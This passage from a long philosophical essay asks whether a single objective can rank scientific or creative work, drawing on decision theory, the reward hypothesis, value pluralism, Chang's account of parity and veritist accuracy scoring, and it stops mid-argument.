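# Whether a single objective can define optimal scientific or creative output

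## What it would mean for one objective to define the best output

In engineering and economics, an objective is a rule that gives every possible output a score, with higher scores for better outputs. A chemist who wants a better catalyst, for example, can use reaction yield as her objective and rank candidate materials by it. Applying this idea to theories, discoveries, poems and pictures raises the questions of whether any rule could identify the best of them, and whether a scientist, artist or computer program that pursued the rule would produce good ones.

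An *optimum* is a permitted output that scores at least as high as every other permitted output. Several outputs may tie for the top score, or there may be no optimum if scores can rise without limit. A *criterion* is one respect in which outputs can be better or worse, such as accuracy, originality or cost, and an objective may use one criterion or combine many. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. For example, battery researchers may improve a measured property of an electrolyte, but they want a good battery, so *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends testing the whole cell afterwards.

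Proxies can mislead. In *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran computer searches for new antibiotics. A program that kept its starting objectives increased the predicted antibacterial activity of its molecules, but they were markedly less drug-like than those from a version that could revise its objectives. Drug-likeness is also a computed estimate, so this comparison sets one proxy against another.

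### When a ranking can become a number

An editor can judge that one paper is better than another without giving either a number. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, specifies exactly when scores can represent such judgements. A function *u* matches a ranking if *u*(A) ≤ *u*(B) exactly when B is at least as good as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a theorem that, for a finite set of items, such a function exists if and only if the ranking meets two conditions.

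- Completeness: of any two items, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

If both conditions hold, the items can be ranked from worst to best, with ties sharing a rank, and each item's rank can serve as its score. No score can work if either condition fails, because any two numbers can be compared and those comparisons never form a cycle.

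Judgements sometimes run in a circle. A buyer might compare cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and C and A on beauty, because those features stand out in each pair. She may then prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. Referees who judge each pair of papers by whatever stands out in that pair may form circular preferences in the same way. The philosopher Larry Temkin sees no reason why comparisons of this sort should be transitive. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better" means, and that the worth of a fully described option cannot depend on what it is compared with.

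For some infinite sets, completeness and transitivity are not enough, and a third condition is needed. Suppose accuracy and originality can each take any value on a continuous scale, and a judge gives accuracy absolute priority, using originality only to break ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* credit the economist Gerard Debreu with showing that no ordinary score can represent such a ranking. At each level of accuracy, the most original paper must score higher than the least original one, which leaves a gap between their scores. Gaps at different levels cannot overlap, and every gap contains a fraction, so each level needs its own fraction. But all the fractions fit in a list, while the levels of a continuous scale do not, so there are too few fractions. The third condition is that there is a list of reference items such that, whenever one item is better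 than another, something on the list ranks between them or level with one of them. Any set that fits in a list meets this condition, so completeness and transitivity are enough for it. Written work is such a set, because every text is a finite string of symbols and all such strings fit in one endless list.

A score built in this way records only the order of results, so 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking as 1,000, 2 and 1. This becomes a problem when the results of research are uncertain. Suppose one project has even chances of a result scored 2 or 4, and another has even chances of 0 or 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the top score from 5 to 10 doesn't change the order of the results, but it gives the second project the higher average, 5 against 3. Comparing uncertain projects therefore requires distances between results. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern,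 following Frank Ramsey, derived these distances from further judgements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A person judges what chance of the best result, with the worst as the alternative, is as good as the middle result for certain. If the answer is three in four, the middle result is three quarters of the way from the worst to the best on the scale.

A judge can hold that accuracy and originality are separate values, neither a form of the other, and still say which of any two papers is better overall. The dispute between value monism (there is one fundamental kind of value) and value pluralism (there are several) is therefore separate from the question of whether an overall score exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) describes James Griffin as denying that plural values make items incomparable.

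A similar dispute exists in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a numerical reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of one such number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to be true, without affirming or rejecting it. From these conditions, *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can encode only goals under which any two outcomes can be compared. Defenders of a single reward answer that one number can hold a weighted combination of many objectives, an argument that *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes and disputes. A single score can serve several aims in this way, but it cannot represent a pair of outcomes that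 has no ranking.

### Three papers and four claims

For example, a journal might receive three submissions. Paper A carefully repeats a known experiment, paper B proposes a bold theory with unresolved problems, and paper C is a weaker repetition of the experiment in A. The editor scores each paper from 0 to 10 for accuracy and originality. The last two columns give weighted sums, calculated by multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results.

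| Paper | Accuracy | Originality | Sum, equal weights | Sum, accuracy counted four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (replication) | 9 | 2 | 11 | 38 |
| B (new theory) | 5 | 8 | 13 | 28 |
| C (weaker replication) | 7 | 1 | 8 | 29 |

An option is *undominated* when no other is at least as good on every criterion and better on one. A beats C on both criteria, so C is dominated and ranks below A whatever positive weights the editor picks. A and B are both undominated, so their order depends on the weights, and B comes first in one column and last in the other. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (Kloumann and Tygert, 2020) makes the same observation about whole societies. There are many undominated states, which economists call Pareto optima, and the dispute is over which of them to choose.

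Someone who says that one objective could define the best research may be making any of four claims about a case like this.

The *ranking claim* is that all outputs of a kind fall in a single order from worse to better. It fails here if neither A nor B is better and they are not equal either. Scoring every such pair as a tie would lead to a contradiction. B and C are also such a pair, since C is more accurate and less original than B. B would then tie with both A and C, so A would have to tie with C, but A is plainly better than C.

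The *specification claim* is that someone can write this order down, compute it or learn it before the outputs exist. Suppose the true order is B, A, C, because B's theory will found a new field in thirty years. The ranking claim holds, but the editor may find no evidence of that order in the manuscripts. A rule written afterwards doesn't help. As Kloumann and Tygert remark, one can always define a function that equals 1 for whatever actually happened and 0 for everything else, but nobody can use it to optimise anything. Even a precisely defined quantity can be impossible to compute. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and no program can compute this length for every text. The specification claim depends on the ranking claim, since nobody can write down an order that does not exist, although an editor can always write down some formula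 and call its results the order.

The *search claim* is that rewarding progress on the objective is a good way to reach outputs that score high on it. Suppose the journal announces that it will add accuracy to originality, and that this is the correct rule. A laboratory starts from C and keeps only revisions that raise the total. Better controls take it from 8 to A's 11. To reach B's 13, it would have to rebuild the paper around the new theory, but the first draft of that version has accuracy 3 and originality 6, for a total of 9, so the laboratory discards it and stays at 11. Moral philosophers draw a similar distinction between a criterion of right action and a procedure for deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who constantly aims at the best consequences may bring about worse ones for that reason, and that this doesn't refute the criterion. Conversely,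 the search claim can hold where the ranking claim fails. If A and B are incomparable and the journal rewards accuracy alone, laboratories may easily reach an accuracy of 9, but that won't make A better than B.

Finally, the *collection claim* is that the best body of work consists of the items that score highest individually. Suppose the journal has room for two papers and the correct score counts accuracy four times. The top two are A and C, which repeat the same experiment, and B comes last, one point behind C. But an issue with A and B would offer a well-tested result and a theory to test next, and could easily be the better issue. If the three papers covered unrelated subjects for separate readers, the value of an issue might simply be the sum of the values of its papers. The collection claim would then hold even if the editor could not learn the scores in advance.

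### Two places to start from

Many researchers who automate experiments assume that discovery is optimisation. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) call it "fundamentally an optimization problem" over a space of theories and experiments, though they allow that research has several goals, which may have no stable ranking. In *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) claim more modestly that optimisation is the best description of discovery in many cases. The researcher specifies a design space (what she can vary), the constraints and the objective. In their antibody example, the design space is the set of amino-acid sequences for the region that largely determines whether an antibody recognises its target. The objective is the strength of binding, and the constraints exclude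 sequences that could not work as a drug. Because tests are slow and expensive, a statistical model predicts how strongly untested sequences will bind and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A second rule then chooses the next test by balancing sequences predicted to bind well against those whose binding is most uncertain. The case for this method is strongest when the design space is huge. By their account, a typical materials problem has 5 to 15 variables, and researchers explore less than 0.1 per cent of the feasible designs.

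The same framing can be extended from design to scientific inquiry as a whole. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) treats science as a policy for choosing the next test, with weights on prediction, causality, explanation, novelty, information, cost and risk. It rightly calls the formula schematic, since somebody has to decide how much each of the seven matters. Grace and Maher (2014) faced the same problem in *Using Computational Creativity to Guide Data-Intensive Scientific Discovery*, where they proposed a search for hypotheses about why students succeed, with novelty, value and surprise as the objective. They declined to add up the different dimensions of performance to measure value because, they argued, no objective weighting exists, but they still planned to combine novelty, value and surprise into one number. They also accepted that the objective would change with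 every discovery, because a hypothesis stops being novel once the system has found several like it.

The opposing view is that setting the criteria for success in advance assumes the problem is already understood. *What Gets Lost When Science Is Optimised*, an essay on a Springer Nature site for researchers, argues that stating an objective requires knowing which variables matter, which researchers in a young or poorly understood field usually don't. An observation that would show the framing of the problem to be wrong tends to look like contamination or a failed run, so an automated pipeline filters it out. Searching more thoroughly within the wrong framing only entrenches it. The essay accepts optimisation where the objective is clear, but it names no particular discovery that such a pipeline would have missed, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. Du and colleagues, who build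 optimising systems, concede much of the point when they write that the right objectives are seldom known at the start.

An optimiser's objective can be knowledge instead of performance. Yu and colleagues mention methods that choose each experiment for the information it will yield, and *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes campaigns that deliberately test a mediocre condition because rival explanations predict different results there. These methods answer the objection that optimisation can only improve measures such as yield and strength. They are a weaker answer to the objection about frames, because a program can calculate how far an experiment will separate rival explanations only if someone has already supplied those explanations. The question has to be chosen even earlier. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says a useful question should be open, answerable, specific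 and important enough to justify its cost, and describes importance as partly epistemic and partly social. A program may be able to estimate how much uncertainty an answer would remove, but the social part of importance depends on what people want from science.

### What would count as an answer

Disagreement among judges does not refute the ranking claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps in a ranking that more knowledge or reflection would close in exactly one way, gaps that could close in several ways, and gaps that nothing can close. An editor who hesitates between papers A and B may only need to read them again. Refuting the claim requires a pair with no single correct order, or a cycle (A above B, B above C, C above A), that remains even for judges who know everything relevant. A forced choice does not support the claim either, because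 an editor who has room for only one paper does not make the other worse by choosing it. Nobody can check every pair, so support for the claim has to come from arguments about what value is.

The natural test of the specification claim is whether a rule fixed beforehand ranks work as well-informed judges later do, including work unlike anything used to build the rule. One formula's failure would be weaker evidence against the claim than a general reason for failure, for instance that important work changes the standards by which people judge it. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) proposes tests that bear on the earlier step of posing the problem. Evaluators give a system an overly broad question, a proxy objective, or observations that cannot reveal the mechanism, and see whether it fixes the fault. Success would weaken the complaint that machines stay within the frame they are given, but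 would not refute it, because whoever planted the fault already knew it was one.

An experiment can test the search claim by comparing the best scores reached by two searches that start from the same place with the same budget. One search is rewarded for raising the score, and the other for something else, such as producing outputs unlike earlier ones. The result may well differ between kinds of problem, so a test on one kind settles little about the others.

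The general collection claim is false if, in even one case, replacing a higher-scoring item with a lower-scoring one improves the whole collection. It is harder to find out how often this happens in real science and art, because that requires a way of judging a collection that does more than add up its members' scores.

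## Whether value is of one kind and always comparable

Philosophers have disagreed since Plato about how many kinds of value there are. *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (Heathwood, 2015) begins with Plato's *Philebus*, in which Philebus holds that pleasure is the good, Socrates argues for knowledge, and the discussion ends in agreement that the best life mixes the two. Value monists believe that everything else of worth gets its worth from one fundamental value. Value pluralists believe there are several fundamental values, which do not reduce to one another or to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "supervalue". Bentham, Mill and Moore all took monism for granted or defended it, and pluralism became the dominant view only fairly recently, according to *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*.

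Heathwood's test for whether someone holds one basic value or several is to ask what makes each thing she values good. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good, may value both the pleasure of coffee and the pleasure of finishing a proof, but she is a monist because she thinks each is good for the same reason, that it is a pleasure. By this test, an editor who prizes accuracy and originality is a monist if she prizes both only because they add to human understanding, and a pluralist if she thinks each is worth having for itself. An editor who says she values "scientific merit" could be either, because the phrase may refer to one value or to a list of them.

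Most of this debate concerns morality and human welfare, and Heathwood explicitly sets aside judgements such as "'Aubade' is a good poem". The arguments apply to scientific papers and poems only if their premises are also true of such works.

### Common measures and regrets

Monists can argue from the fact that people choose sensibly between very different goods. Heathwood sets out the reasoning roughly as follows.

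1. If there are several fundamental values, some goods are incomparable: neither is better than the other, and they are not equally good.
2. Nobody can be justified in choosing one incomparable good over another.
3. A justified choice is always possible.
4. So there is only one fundamental value.

The argument for the opening premise is that different kinds of good have no common quantity. Someone who spent part of yesterday enjoying herself and part of it learning something cannot say whether she got more enjoyment or more understanding, just as she cannot say whether the earth's speed is greater than its size.

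Bernard Williams thought this argument assumed that nobody can rationally weigh two considerations without a third by which to compare them, an assumption he called "utterly baseless". He pointed out that people weigh beauty against cost without treating either as a form of the other. The philosopher Ruth Chang adds that a trivial instance of one good is easy to compare with an outstanding instance of another. In Heathwood's example, understanding Einstein's theory of relativity is better than enjoying one lick of a lollipop. Similarly, a landmark measurement is better work than an original but silly conjecture. Nobody could make these judgements if a difference in kind always prevented comparison.

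Pluralists still have to explain how the harder comparisons work. James Griffin proposed a scale of overall worth that is not itself a further value. Michael Stocker suggested comparing a morning of philosophy with a morning on the beach by asking which makes for a better-spent day. Heathwood finds it hard to tell whether such proposals do more than introduce a supervalue under another name. The proposals also leave the relative weights of the values unexplained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that simply stipulating the weights, as a recipe fixes the proportions of gin and vermouth in a martini, would explain nothing. Some pluralists instead hold that either choice is permissible when two goods are incomparable, and others, including Williams, accept that certain conflicts have no rational resolution.

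Stocker's own argument for pluralism starts from regret.

1. A person who rightly chooses the better of two goods can rationally regret losing the lesser one.
2. This regret is rational only if the lesser good had something valuable that the better one lacks.
3. If there were only one kind of value, the better good would lack nothing of value that the lesser one had.
4. So there is more than one kind of value.

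Suppose that lying on the beach would make for a better day than a philosophical discussion that yields a modest insight. Someone who chooses the beach may still reasonably feel that she has missed something. But it would make no sense to choose a large chocolate milkshake over a medium one and then regret missing the medium one.

Hurka (1996) replied that the lost good need only be a different instance of value, which a monist can allow. Suppose one act gives Ben ten units of pleasure and another gives Carl five. Someone who rightly helps Ben can regret that Carl got nothing, even if pleasure is the only good. Stocker answered, in an exchange in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, that this regret is rational only if pluralism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly agrees with him, because a monist who counts only total pleasure cannot call Carl's loss a moral loss.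 But Hooker (1996) thought Hurka had conclusively refuted the argument. Hurka's reply works well for research. An editor who valued only understanding could print paper A, the replication, and still regret losing paper B, the new theory, because B would have helped readers understand something else.

Even if Stocker is right, he doesn't undermine the claim that every pair can be ranked, because his argument starts from a choice in which one option is better. Monism doesn't establish that claim either, so the claim needs a separate argument. Franz Brentano, writing about pleasure alone, thought it absurd to say that listening to Beethoven gave someone 127 times the pleasure of a good cigar. Heathwood replies that one pleasure could still be greater than the other, just not by an exact multiple. But if pleasures differ in quality as well as amount, as Mill believed, a monist may also find pairs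 that she cannot rank.

### Neither better nor equal

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Each is ahead in some respects, but suppose that neither is more creative overall. If they were equally creative, then a Mozart slightly more creative than the real one would have to be more creative than Michelangelo. But it is hard to believe that so small a change could settle the comparison. If it doesn't, then the real Mozart is not more creative than Michelangelo, nor less creative, nor equally creative.

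In the general form of what Chang calls the small-improvement argument, A is neither better nor worse than B, and a slightly improved A is better than the original A but still not better than B. Every such comparison must be made in some respect, such as creativity, though that respect may just be a list of everything relevant. For example, "Mozart is better" is incomplete without "at music" or "at chess".

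One objection is that people don't know the true ranking. Mozart may have been slightly more creative without anyone being able to tell. Chang replies with the case of a drinker who finds that a sharp, pungent coffee tastes neither better nor worse to her than a soothing, fragrant tea, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. Ignorance is hard to believe here, because she has tasted both and is the authority on which tastes better to her.

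Nobody has that kind of authority over which of two papers is better, so a sceptic can accept the drinks example without accepting the same conclusion about research. Chang therefore turns to an appointments committee comparing the philosophical talent that two candidates have shown in their writings. The members read everything, argue at length, consult outside opinion and conclude that neither has shown more talent. They believe their evidence supports this verdict, rather than leaving the question open. If such verdicts are common, the sceptic must explain why careful judges keep making the same mistake. The committee could still be wrong, since its members may have weighed the evidence badly.

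Chang also has a version that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. Suppose that the first of two very different careers would be better than the second with a high enough salary and worse with a low enough one, and that a single dollar can never take it from worse to better. Then at some salary in between, the first career is neither better nor worse. If the careers were equally good at that salary, fifty cents more would make the first one better and fifty cents less would make it worse. A single dollar would then take it from worse to better, which contradicts the assumption. So the careers are not equally good at that salary either.

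The assumption that a dollar never matters resembles a premise in the ancient sorites puzzle, that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Philosophers usually explain the puzzle by saying that "heap" is vague, and John Broome says that "better than" is vague too. On his view, it is neither true nor false that Mozart was more creative, just as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. One of the three ordinary relations does hold, on this view, but it is indeterminate which.

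Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for pairs that are definitely neither better nor worse nor equal. He relies on a "collapsing principle", which says roughly that if it is false that B is better than A, and not false that A is better than B, then A is better than B. Suppose a range of slightly different Mozarts were definitely neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo. Mozarts above that range, across a blurred border, would definitely be more creative. For a Mozart on the border, it would be false that Michelangelo was more creative, and neither true nor false that Mozart was. The principle then implies that this Mozart was more creative, so the border would be sharp. Broome finds a sharp border incredible, so he concludes that there is no such range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls the principle controversial and reports many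 proposed counterexamples. A simpler point in Broome's favour is that everyone already accepts vagueness, while a new relation between values needs a defence.

Chang answers that people may settle the two sorts of case differently. If Jack and Jill have to sort people into "bald" and "not bald", they could each toss a coin for a borderline man, and they would have no real disagreement if they put him in different piles. If they differ over whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, a coin toss would be out of place, because each can give reasons and either may persuade the other. A defender of vagueness can say that Jack and Jill are only weighting the aspects of creativity differently, and that each weighting is an acceptable way of making the word "creative" precise. Chang replies that people can also argue about which weights to choose. She allows that there might be a kind of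 vagueness whose borderline cases people can argue about, but says that nobody has yet described it. This challenge is fair, but arguments about borderline art and borderline science are common enough that such an account doesn't seem hopeless.

### Comparable all the same

Many philosophers who accept the small-improvement argument conclude that the items are incomparable. Joseph Raz drew this conclusion from a choice between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. In his view, reasons make both careers eligible and the person then simply chooses. (The word "incommensurable" is common here too, but Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, separates this use from the one that Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend made famous in the philosophy of science.)

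Chang thinks Raz reaches his conclusion too soon, and she argues against it with a chain of sculptors. It starts with Michelangelo and ends with the hopeless Talentlessi, and each sculptor is slightly worse than the one before in a single respect of creativity. Mozart is clearly comparable with Talentlessi, because he is far more creative. Chang appeals to the principle that a small change in one respect cannot make two very different items incomparable if they were comparable before. So Mozart is also comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, with the next one up, and eventually with Michelangelo. If Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, but neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, a fourth relation must hold between them. Chang calls this relation parity, or being "on a par".

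She restricts the principle to cases in which strength in one respect can offset weakness in another. Suppose one arrangement gives you 10 units of well-being and me 9, while another gives you 9 and me 10. If nobody can compare your well-being with mine, and an arrangement is better only if someone gains and nobody loses, then the two are incomparable. Raising your share in the second from 9 to 10 makes it better than the first, so here a small change does create comparability. The same can happen for an editor who refuses to trade any accuracy for any originality. The chain argument can persuade only someone who already thinks that the two trade off, however roughly.

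A chain can also break if small changes add up to a new kind of value. In Chang's example, raising a lawyer's salary from $82,000 to $515,600 also makes her a member of the upper class, which may matter separately. Steady gains in a measurement's precision might eventually let researchers test a theory they could not test before. Chang answers that she needs only one unbroken chain, and that the sculptors form one.

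Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, raises the deeper worry that the principle may assume what Chang has to prove. Someone who believes that Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi but not with Michelangelo already believes that comparability ends somewhere along the chain. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, asks whether the chain is another sorites that relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Chang doubts that the word is vague, because comparability doesn't come in degrees, but she doesn't treat this as decisive. The chain argument therefore looks weaker than the small-improvement argument, and it doesn't refute Raz's position.

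Elizabeth Anderson holds that a comparison of value is neither true nor false if it has no practical point, and that a complete ranking of all works of art by aesthetic value would be "foolish, boring, and stultifying". Chang replies that people sometimes do have to compare the goods Anderson has in mind. For instance, a museum that can afford only one picture has a reason to compare two, but this gives nobody a reason to rank every picture ever painted.

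### Scores for items on a par

A single score cannot represent parity, in which two artists are comparable but neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. It cannot represent incomparability either. If Mozart and another artist had different scores, one would rank as more creative. If their scores were equal, any improvement that raised Mozart's score would put him ahead, but a slight improvement need not do so when two artists are on a par.

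Several scoring functions together can represent two items as on a par, which a single function cannot. The idea draws on Wlodek Rabinowicz, who defines value relations through preferences. X is better than Y if a rational person must prefer X, and they are on a par if she may prefer either. If each permissible pattern of preferences has its own scoring function, then X is better than Y when every function scores X higher, they are equal when every function ties them, and they are on a par when some functions score X higher and others score Y higher.

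The two weighted sums for the journal's papers can serve as a small set of this kind. The table also includes a version of A with one more point for originality.

| Paper | Sum, equal weights | Sum, accuracy counted four times |
|---|---|---|
| A (replication) | 11 | 38 |
| Improved A | 12 | 39 |
| B (new theory) | 13 | 28 |
| C (weaker replication) | 8 | 29 |

The improved A scores higher than A in both columns, but neither version scores higher than B in both, as in the small-improvement argument. Adding three points of originality instead of one would raise A to 14 and 41 and make it better than B, so a large improvement can settle a comparison even when a small one doesn't.

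Such a table cannot show whether A and B are on a par, since defenders of the rival views can use it too. Raz would take disagreement between columns as a mark of incomparability. Broome would treat each column as an acceptable way of making "better" precise. Someone who attributes the disagreement to ignorance would treat the columns as guesses at the one true score, and could sensibly average them, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. Averaging makes no sense if the papers are on a par, because it would impose an order that does not exist.

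The method may also be too simple to handle parity. Johan Gustafsson argues that if Chang's reasoning works for values, it should also work for preferences, so a person could have a fourth attitude besides preferring X, preferring Y and being indifferent. A scoring function for that person's preferences would then have the original problem.

Caspar Hare introduced a further puzzle about uncertain projects. Suppose one coin toss decides the outcome of two projects. The first yields the improved A on heads and an improved B, with one more point for originality, on tails. The second yields B on heads and A on tails. The two results are on a par whichever way the coin lands, so it is hard to say why the first project is better. Yet the first is certain to produce an improved paper, and Hare would choose it. The scoring functions also rank it higher, with averages of 13 against 12 under equal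 weights and 34 against 33 when accuracy counts four times. Any function that scores each improved paper above its original must also rank the first project higher. Philosophers disagree about whether this ranking is correct.

### Best options and unbeaten ones

If A and B are on a par, the journal has no best paper, since a best paper would have to be at least as good as each of the others. A and B are both unbeaten, meaning that no other paper is better, while C is beaten by A. The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes optimising, which means choosing an option at least as good as every other, from maximising, which means choosing one that is not worse than any other. If "better than" is transitive, a finite set of options always contains an unbeaten one, even when it contains no best one. Being unbeaten is more demanding than being undominated, since a paper that leads on one criterion may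 still be worse than another paper on every reasonable weighting.

Sen and Raz would call choosing either unbeaten paper justified. Chang agrees if the papers are on a par, but thinks no choice between incomparable options can be justified. The same table fits both cases, so it can't show whether Chang would call the choice justified.

A series of such choices can leave an editor with a worse paper than the one she started with. Having accepted A, she might swap it for B, since B is not worse, and later swap B for C for the same reason, even though C is worse than A. Broome sees nothing irrational in this if she has repudiated her earlier choice by the time she makes the later one. Chang's remedy is for the editor to commit to A when she chooses it over an option on a par with it, which can give her a reason to keep it. A simpler safeguard is to remember the papers already given up and never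 accept one that is worse than any of them.

If some comparisons are hard only because we don't know which output is better, the ranking claim can still be true, and the whole difficulty lies with the specification claim. If they are hard because "better" is vague, every acceptable way of making it precise gives a complete order, but none of these orders is uniquely correct. Someone who writes down a single objective then has to choose how to settle some comparisons, and could have chosen differently without error.

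If even one pair of outputs is on a par or incomparable, the ranking claim is false for outputs of that kind. An objective could still rank many other pairs correctly, and how many depends on which weightings are reasonable. If accuracy and originality may take any positive weights, one paper is better than another only when it is at least as good on both and better on one, so most serious papers will be unranked against each other. If the reasonable weights lie close together, only closely matched papers will be unranked. Narrowing the range of weights for research requires an account of what research is for.

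## Whether science has a single aim

The most familiar view of research is that it aims to find out what is true. Philosophers call the strictest version veritism, a term Alvin Goldman introduced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* defines it as the view that, from the standpoint of knowledge, only true belief is good for its own sake and only false belief is bad for its own sake. On this view, evidence, careful method and expert agreement matter only because they lead to true beliefs. Goldman (1999) remarks in *Social Epistemology* that a consensus that the earth is flat would be no great intellectual achievement. He allows that other values may outweigh truth, so a veritist can still oppose a cruel experiment that would reveal something true.

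A veritist editor would rate papers by how much they improve readers' beliefs. Originality would count only because an original paper can tell readers something they don't already believe. Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories, such as simplicity and scope, would count only as signs of truth or ways of reaching more of it.

Usefulness is another candidate for the single aim, and it partly explains why people want truth. A theorem named after Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good shows that a free experiment never lowers the expected value of a later decision, and raises it if some possible result would change the decision. David Miller objected that in much theoretical science no decision depends on the result. Physicists spent billions of dollars finding out whether the Higgs boson exists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) argues that the search was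 worthwhile for its effect on our beliefs, regardless of any practical benefits.

### Scoring beliefs for accuracy

Goldman applies veritism to degrees of belief, or *credences*, which run from 0 to 1. Someone whose credence in a claim rises from 0.4 to 0.8 has gained if the claim is true and lost if it is false. Measuring the gain requires a rule for how far a credence is from the truth. The best-known rule is the Brier score, which meteorologists first used to grade weather forecasts.

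Suppose a geologist is considering three possible main causes of an extinction, exactly one of which is right. Her credences are 0.6 for an asteroid impact, 0.3 for volcanic eruptions and 0.1 for a fall in sea level. The Brier score squares the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for the right hypothesis, 0 for the others) and adds up the squares.

- If the impact did it, her penalty is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26.
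- If the eruptions did it, her penalty is 0.6² + 0.7² + 0.1² = 0.86.
- If the sea level did it, her penalty is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.9² = 1.26.

She would receive a penalty of 0 if she were certain of the right answer and 2 if she were certain of a wrong one. Lower penalties are better, so the objective is the negative of the penalty.

Squaring the gaps removes a reason to exaggerate. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in a claim. If the penalty were the size of the gap, she would expect a penalty of 0.48 for keeping that credence and only 0.4 for becoming certain. With squared gaps, she expects 0.24 for keeping it and still 0.4 for becoming certain. A scoring rule is *proper* if, as with squared gaps, a person always expects to do best with the credence she actually has.

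The aim of accuracy can also explain rules of reasoning that seem unrelated to it. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 in a claim and 0.3 in its negation, which add up to more than 1. Her penalty is 0.13 if the claim is true and 1.13 if it is false. With credences of 0.75 and 0.25, her penalty would be 0.125 or 1.125, so she would be more accurate either way. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved a general version of this result for the Brier score and some other measures. Whenever credences violate the laws of probability, some set of credences that satisfies those laws is more accurate however the world turns out. This is a good argument for veritism, because a single aim yields a rule that reasoners would otherwise have to accept without explanation.

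Many scoring rules are proper, so propriety alone doesn't determine a single score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes two sets of conditions that single out the Brier score. But Levinstein argues in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* that the right rule for a person depends on the sorts of decision she expects to face. If so, the choice of rule is partly practical.

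Once the geologist has settled on a rule, she can use it to rank experiments. Her expected penalty now is 0.54, the average of the three penalties weighted by her credences. A test that identified the cause would reduce it to zero. A test that showed only whether an impact was responsible would reduce it by 0.39 on average, and a similar test for sea level would reduce it by 0.14. If her credences are reasonable, this is the kind of rule the specification claim requires, because it ranks experiments before their results exist.

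### Truths not worth having

But a dispute over which of three soups is the twelfth item on a café menu, with credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, would receive exactly the same numbers. Philosophers call this problem the trivial truths objection. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, asks whether someone who declines to spend an evening memorising the phone book for Topeka, Kansas, has missed anything worth regretting. A related objection is that anyone who wants as many truths as possible should give up difficult research, which may fail, and count blades of grass instead.

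Goldman's own answer, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a true belief has value when it answers a question that interests the person. Some critics take him to value all truths equally. Another answer is to weight the claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of awarding 10 points for a true belief about the fundamental theory of physics and 1 point for a true belief about the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park. Both answers would help the geologist choose her subject, but someone has to supply the interests or weights, because they don't come from the aim of truth.

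Pritchard (2021), in *In Defence of Veritism*, thinks the objection misunderstands what caring about truth means. He imagines two doors, with a deep truth about the universe behind one and an item from a café menu behind the other. He argues that anyone who loves truth would open the first door for that reason, without needing a second value to guide her. To work out which truths are worth more, he proposes starting from the goals of the intellectually virtuous inquirer, who wants a rich grasp of the nature of things. He rejects the obvious explanation that deep truths are worth more because they lead to more truths, since they usually do but not always.

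A critic will suspect that "a rich grasp of the nature of things" is really a second value. Even if it isn't, nobody could state the idea as precisely as a rule for counting true beliefs, which Pritchard concedes. He defends value monism about inquiry but gives up on a formula, so his defence doesn't help anyone who wants to write the objective down.

### What information is worth

Even when everyone agrees that a question is important, the aim of truth has two parts, believing truths and avoiding errors. William James pointed out that people may weigh them differently. Suppose a true belief earns R points, a false one loses W, and suspending judgement scores nothing. Believing a claim then has a higher expected score than suspending judgement when the claim's probability is above W/(R + W). If R is 1 and W is 2, the threshold is about 0.67, and if R is 2 and W is 3, it is 0.6. If two people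 agree that a claim has a probability of 0.65, the one with the first set of values should therefore suspend judgement and the one with the second should believe it.

Caution carried to its limit is useless, since someone who accepts only "an impact killed them or it didn't" can never be wrong. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore proposed in 1967 that inquirers want two things from an answer, truth and information. Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, sets out how Levi combined them. The value of accepting an answer is a weighted average of its probability and its informational value, and a little algebra turns this into a simpler score that ranks answers in the same way:

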